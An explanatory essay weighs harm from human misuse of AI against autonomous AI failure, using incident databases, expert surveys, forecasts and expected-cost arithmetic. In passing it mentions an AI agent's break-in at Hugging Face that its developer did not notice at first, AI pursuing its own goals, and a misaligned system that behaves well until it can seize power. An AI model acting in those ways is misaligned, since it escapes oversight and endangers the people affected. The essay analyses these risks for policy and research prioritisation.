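Far more incidents are labelled as caused mainly by AI than by people, but some of these may be human misuse rather than autonomous failures. The AI label covers anything harmful that a system does, including generating harmful content, so it may apply to a fake video that a scammer requested. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause, because only 289 incidents in total have a human or other cause.

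Few of the 988 incidents involve the dangers people argue about most. The database puts 283 under malicious actors. Fraud and similar schemes account for 193 of these, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns for another 84, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined. Another 261 incidents are failures of AI systems, but 253 of those involved systems that worked unreliably. The other eight cover the rest of the category, which includes AI that pursues its own goals. Software assigned the labels, so a few labeling errors could reverse a comparison of six with eight.

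The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project, has classified a larger set of the same reports, about 1,600. According to its *How is AI harming us?*, about half of the incidents were intentional, and this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In an earlier version of the data, the project's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all incidents but 57 per cent of those reported in 2025. This trend favours the view that misuse is the main danger, but 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and a single scam rarely costs anything like $1 billion.

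The same project's AI Risk Repository catalogues about 1,700 risks described in 74 earlier frameworks, rather than actual incidents. Counting its entries would therefore show which risks people write about, not which harms occur.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the longest list. Its monitor draws on news reports and showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. The themes don't separate misuse from autonomous failure, because a criminal's hacking and the Hugging Face break-in would both fit under cyberattacks. Some entries are neither misuse nor autonomous failure as defined here, such as a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly training ChatGPT on the company's product database without permission.

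### Why the counts mislead

Any list of incidents depends on what people notice and report. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what he chose to research. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo.

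Misuse is also easy to hide. Suppose people misuse AI to cause harm 1,000 times in a year and AI systems cause harm by accident 100 times. If reporters discover one misuse in 20 and half of the accidents, a list of reported cases will show 50 of each. Accidents can also be missed, because a company may not know what its own agents have done. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI did not know at first. AI companies also choose which cases to publish.

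Even a complete list would count every incident once, whatever its size. In the AI Incident Database, a fake Facebook poster announcing an Indian actor's death is one entry, and so is an American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The MIT project rates severity to correct for this, but severity is hard to judge. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

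### What experts expect

Experts can judge dangers that have not happened yet, but many surveys don't ask them to separate misuse from autonomous failure. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely they thought it was that humanity would suffer "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. A plague that a terrorist made with AI and a takeover by machines would both count, so the answers don't show which the researchers thought more likely.

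AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Substantial or extreme concern was chosen by 83 per cent of respondents for AI making false information easier to spread, and by 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was around 70 per cent for dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, but only 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

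In these answers, researchers expressed more concern about misuse, but a rating of concern is not an estimate of harm. A researcher might be very concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and less concerned about misaligned AI because it seems unlikely, yet expect misaligned AI to kill far more people on average. The answers also predate the agent break-ins of 2026. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

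People who think a survey's questions are biased may be less likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When another survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named existential risk. That is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can take a 5 per cent chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about something else.

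*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on the same scale. They answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

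One of the 24 categories, weapons and cyberattacks, covers the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The experts placed it among the five most severe risks, and among those with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. AI that pursues its own goals was in neither group. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when experts named their top three concerns, at 26.8 per cent.

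This is the best survey evidence for the claim that misuse is the larger danger, but it has three weaknesses. The risk with the highest severity rating, AI with dangerous capabilities, covers harm by both malicious people and misaligned systems. The experts gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how they would have divided that between the two. The five-year limit also favours misuse if autonomous failure would come later. Finally, the severity scale stops at catastrophe, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same score, although the people who most fear autonomous failure do so largely because they think it could kill everyone.

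The probabilities look high. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least about 89 per cent. They aren't independent, since the same bioweapon could fall under several categories, but such a high figure is still a reason to trust the ranking more than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

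The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, got much lower figures from its own expert panel. The panel's question was about AI killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. These figures are lower partly because killing 800 million people is far harder than causing $100 billion in losses.

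The institute now also publishes forecasts by AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 per cent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) lists separate forecasts for AI-related, biological and cyber risks. But terrorists and AI systems could each cause a biological disaster, so these categories don't separate misuse from autonomous failure either.

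Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. That is more than five times the panel's figure for a smaller disaster over a longer period. Organisers of a Harvard event asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the average answer was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference.

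*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that these probabilities come from no validated model or method. The objection isn't to forecasting in general, since one of the paper's two authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and values its work. Forecasters can check predictions about next year's elections and learn from their mistakes, but they can't do that with extinction. The objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so it doesn't support treating the risk as zero.

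Forecasters can make an estimate easier to criticise by breaking it into parts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did this with his own estimates in 2023, separating AI takeover from other ways humanity could fail. In an invented example, a forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent might assign 12 percentage points to takeover, 10 to misuse and 8 to structural causes, counting each possible disaster only once. A critic who thinks alignment will be easy could then dispute only the 12. Separating takeover from everything else helps, but it still leaves misuse and structural risk combined.

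*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning is about autonomous failure, and we can't tell from it which risk is larger without a matching estimate for misuse.

### Expected harm

Multiplying each loss by its probability lets us compare frequent small harms with rare large ones. Suppose misuse causes fifty incidents a year at $1 billion each, and that autonomous failure costs nothing in most years but has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of costing $10 trillion. The expected loss from each is then $50 billion a year.

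0.005 × $10 trillion = $50 billion

Suppose misuse has an expected cost of $50 billion a year and an autonomous failure would cost $10 trillion. The two risks are equal if the yearly chance of the failure is 0.5 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the failure's expected cost is $10 billion a year and misuse is five times as large a risk. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected cost is $200 billion a year and autonomous failure is four times as large a risk.

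This comparison understates the risk from misuse, because it assumes that misuse never causes a catastrophe. Somebody might use AI to help release an engineered plague or start a major war. Suppose such a catastrophe would also cost $10 trillion. The table shows which risk is larger at different yearly probabilities, with the expected cost in brackets.

| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | Autonomous catastrophe: 0.1% ($10bn) | Autonomous catastrophe: 0.5% ($50bn) | Autonomous catastrophe: 2% ($200bn) |
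|---|---|---|---|
| None ($50bn) | Misuse | Equal | Autonomous failure |
| 0.5% ($100bn) | Misuse | Misuse | Autonomous failure |
| 2% ($250bn) | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |

Autonomous failure is the larger risk only if its yearly chance of catastrophe is more than half a percentage point higher than that of misuse. Nobody has measured either probability. The assumed $50 billion a year in losses from ordinary misuse is a high estimate, since no published case of AI-assisted hacking has been shown to cost even $1 billion.

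Waiting would only slowly show how likely an autonomous catastrophe is. The chance of a decade passing without one is 99 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and still 82 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for the lower figure, though the first row of the table depends on which figure is right.

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses by observing smaller ones. If autonomous failures cost $1 million one year, $10 million the next and $100 million the year after, we would have good reason to expect worse. This approach works best when large disasters have the same causes as small ones, as they may in hacking. It works badly for a misaligned system that behaves well until it can seize power, because there might be no smaller failures to observe.

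The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of a 2 per cent chance by 2050 works out at about 0.08 per cent a year. If 800 million people died and each death counted as a loss of $1 million (an arbitrary value), the expected cost would be about $640 billion a year, far more than the $50 billion from ordinary misuse. The comparison would then depend almost entirely on how much of the 2 per cent came from people and how much from AI systems acting on their own, which the panel's figure doesn't show.

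The harm claim assumes that each death belongs to one cause, but some disasters need several causes, and their deaths can't be divided among them. In his essay on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several problems rather than a single event. Suppose that the terrorist attack, government panic and arms race in his scenario lead to a war that kills ten million people, and that the war would not have happened if any of the three had been missing. Preventing any one of them would have saved all ten million, so adding up the lives that each preventive measure would have saved gives thirty million, three times the number who died.

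### Where more work would do the most good

Even a reliable estimate of both risks would not settle the effort claim. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, which advises organisations to put effort into each risk in proportion to its expected harm. This is a sensible starting point when nobody knows how well different measures work. But the value of additional work depends on how much harm it prevents:

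value of the next $100 million = expected harm × share of that harm it removes

Suppose misuse has an expected cost of $50 billion a year and autonomous failure $10 billion. Dividing the budget in proportion to expected cost would give misuse five-sixths of it. But if many people already work on misuse, another $100 million might reduce its harm by only 1 per cent, which saves $500 million. If hardly anyone works on autonomous failure, the same money might reduce its harm by 10 per cent, which saves $1 billion. The next $100 million should then go to autonomous failure, although it is the smaller risk. As the easiest work gets done, each further $100 million will achieve less, and once it removes less than 5 per cent of the harm from autonomous failure, misuse becomes the better choice.

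Researchers have given conflicting advice about which dangers to prioritize. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites one proposal to make catastrophe from superintelligent AI a major research priority and another to give preference to the dangers of more limited systems. A funder choosing between them needs to know what the work would achieve as well as how large the danger is. The effect of the work is also hard to measure, but it is sometimes easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe. For instance, a developer can test whether a new safeguard stops more attacks without knowing how many attacks will come. Some work, such as better monitoring of agents, reduces both risks, so it is useful whichever is larger.

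Some people think the ranking hardly matters for risks that could cause extinction, because humanity could not correct a mistake afterwards. If misuse had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and autonomous failure a 5 per cent chance, eliminating misuse would still leave a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

This is a good argument against ignoring either risk, but how to divide a limited budget still depends on the numbers. If $1 billion could reduce the chance of extinction through misuse from 10 to 9 per cent, or through autonomous failure from 5 to 3 per cent, spending it on preventing autonomous failure would do about twice as much good.
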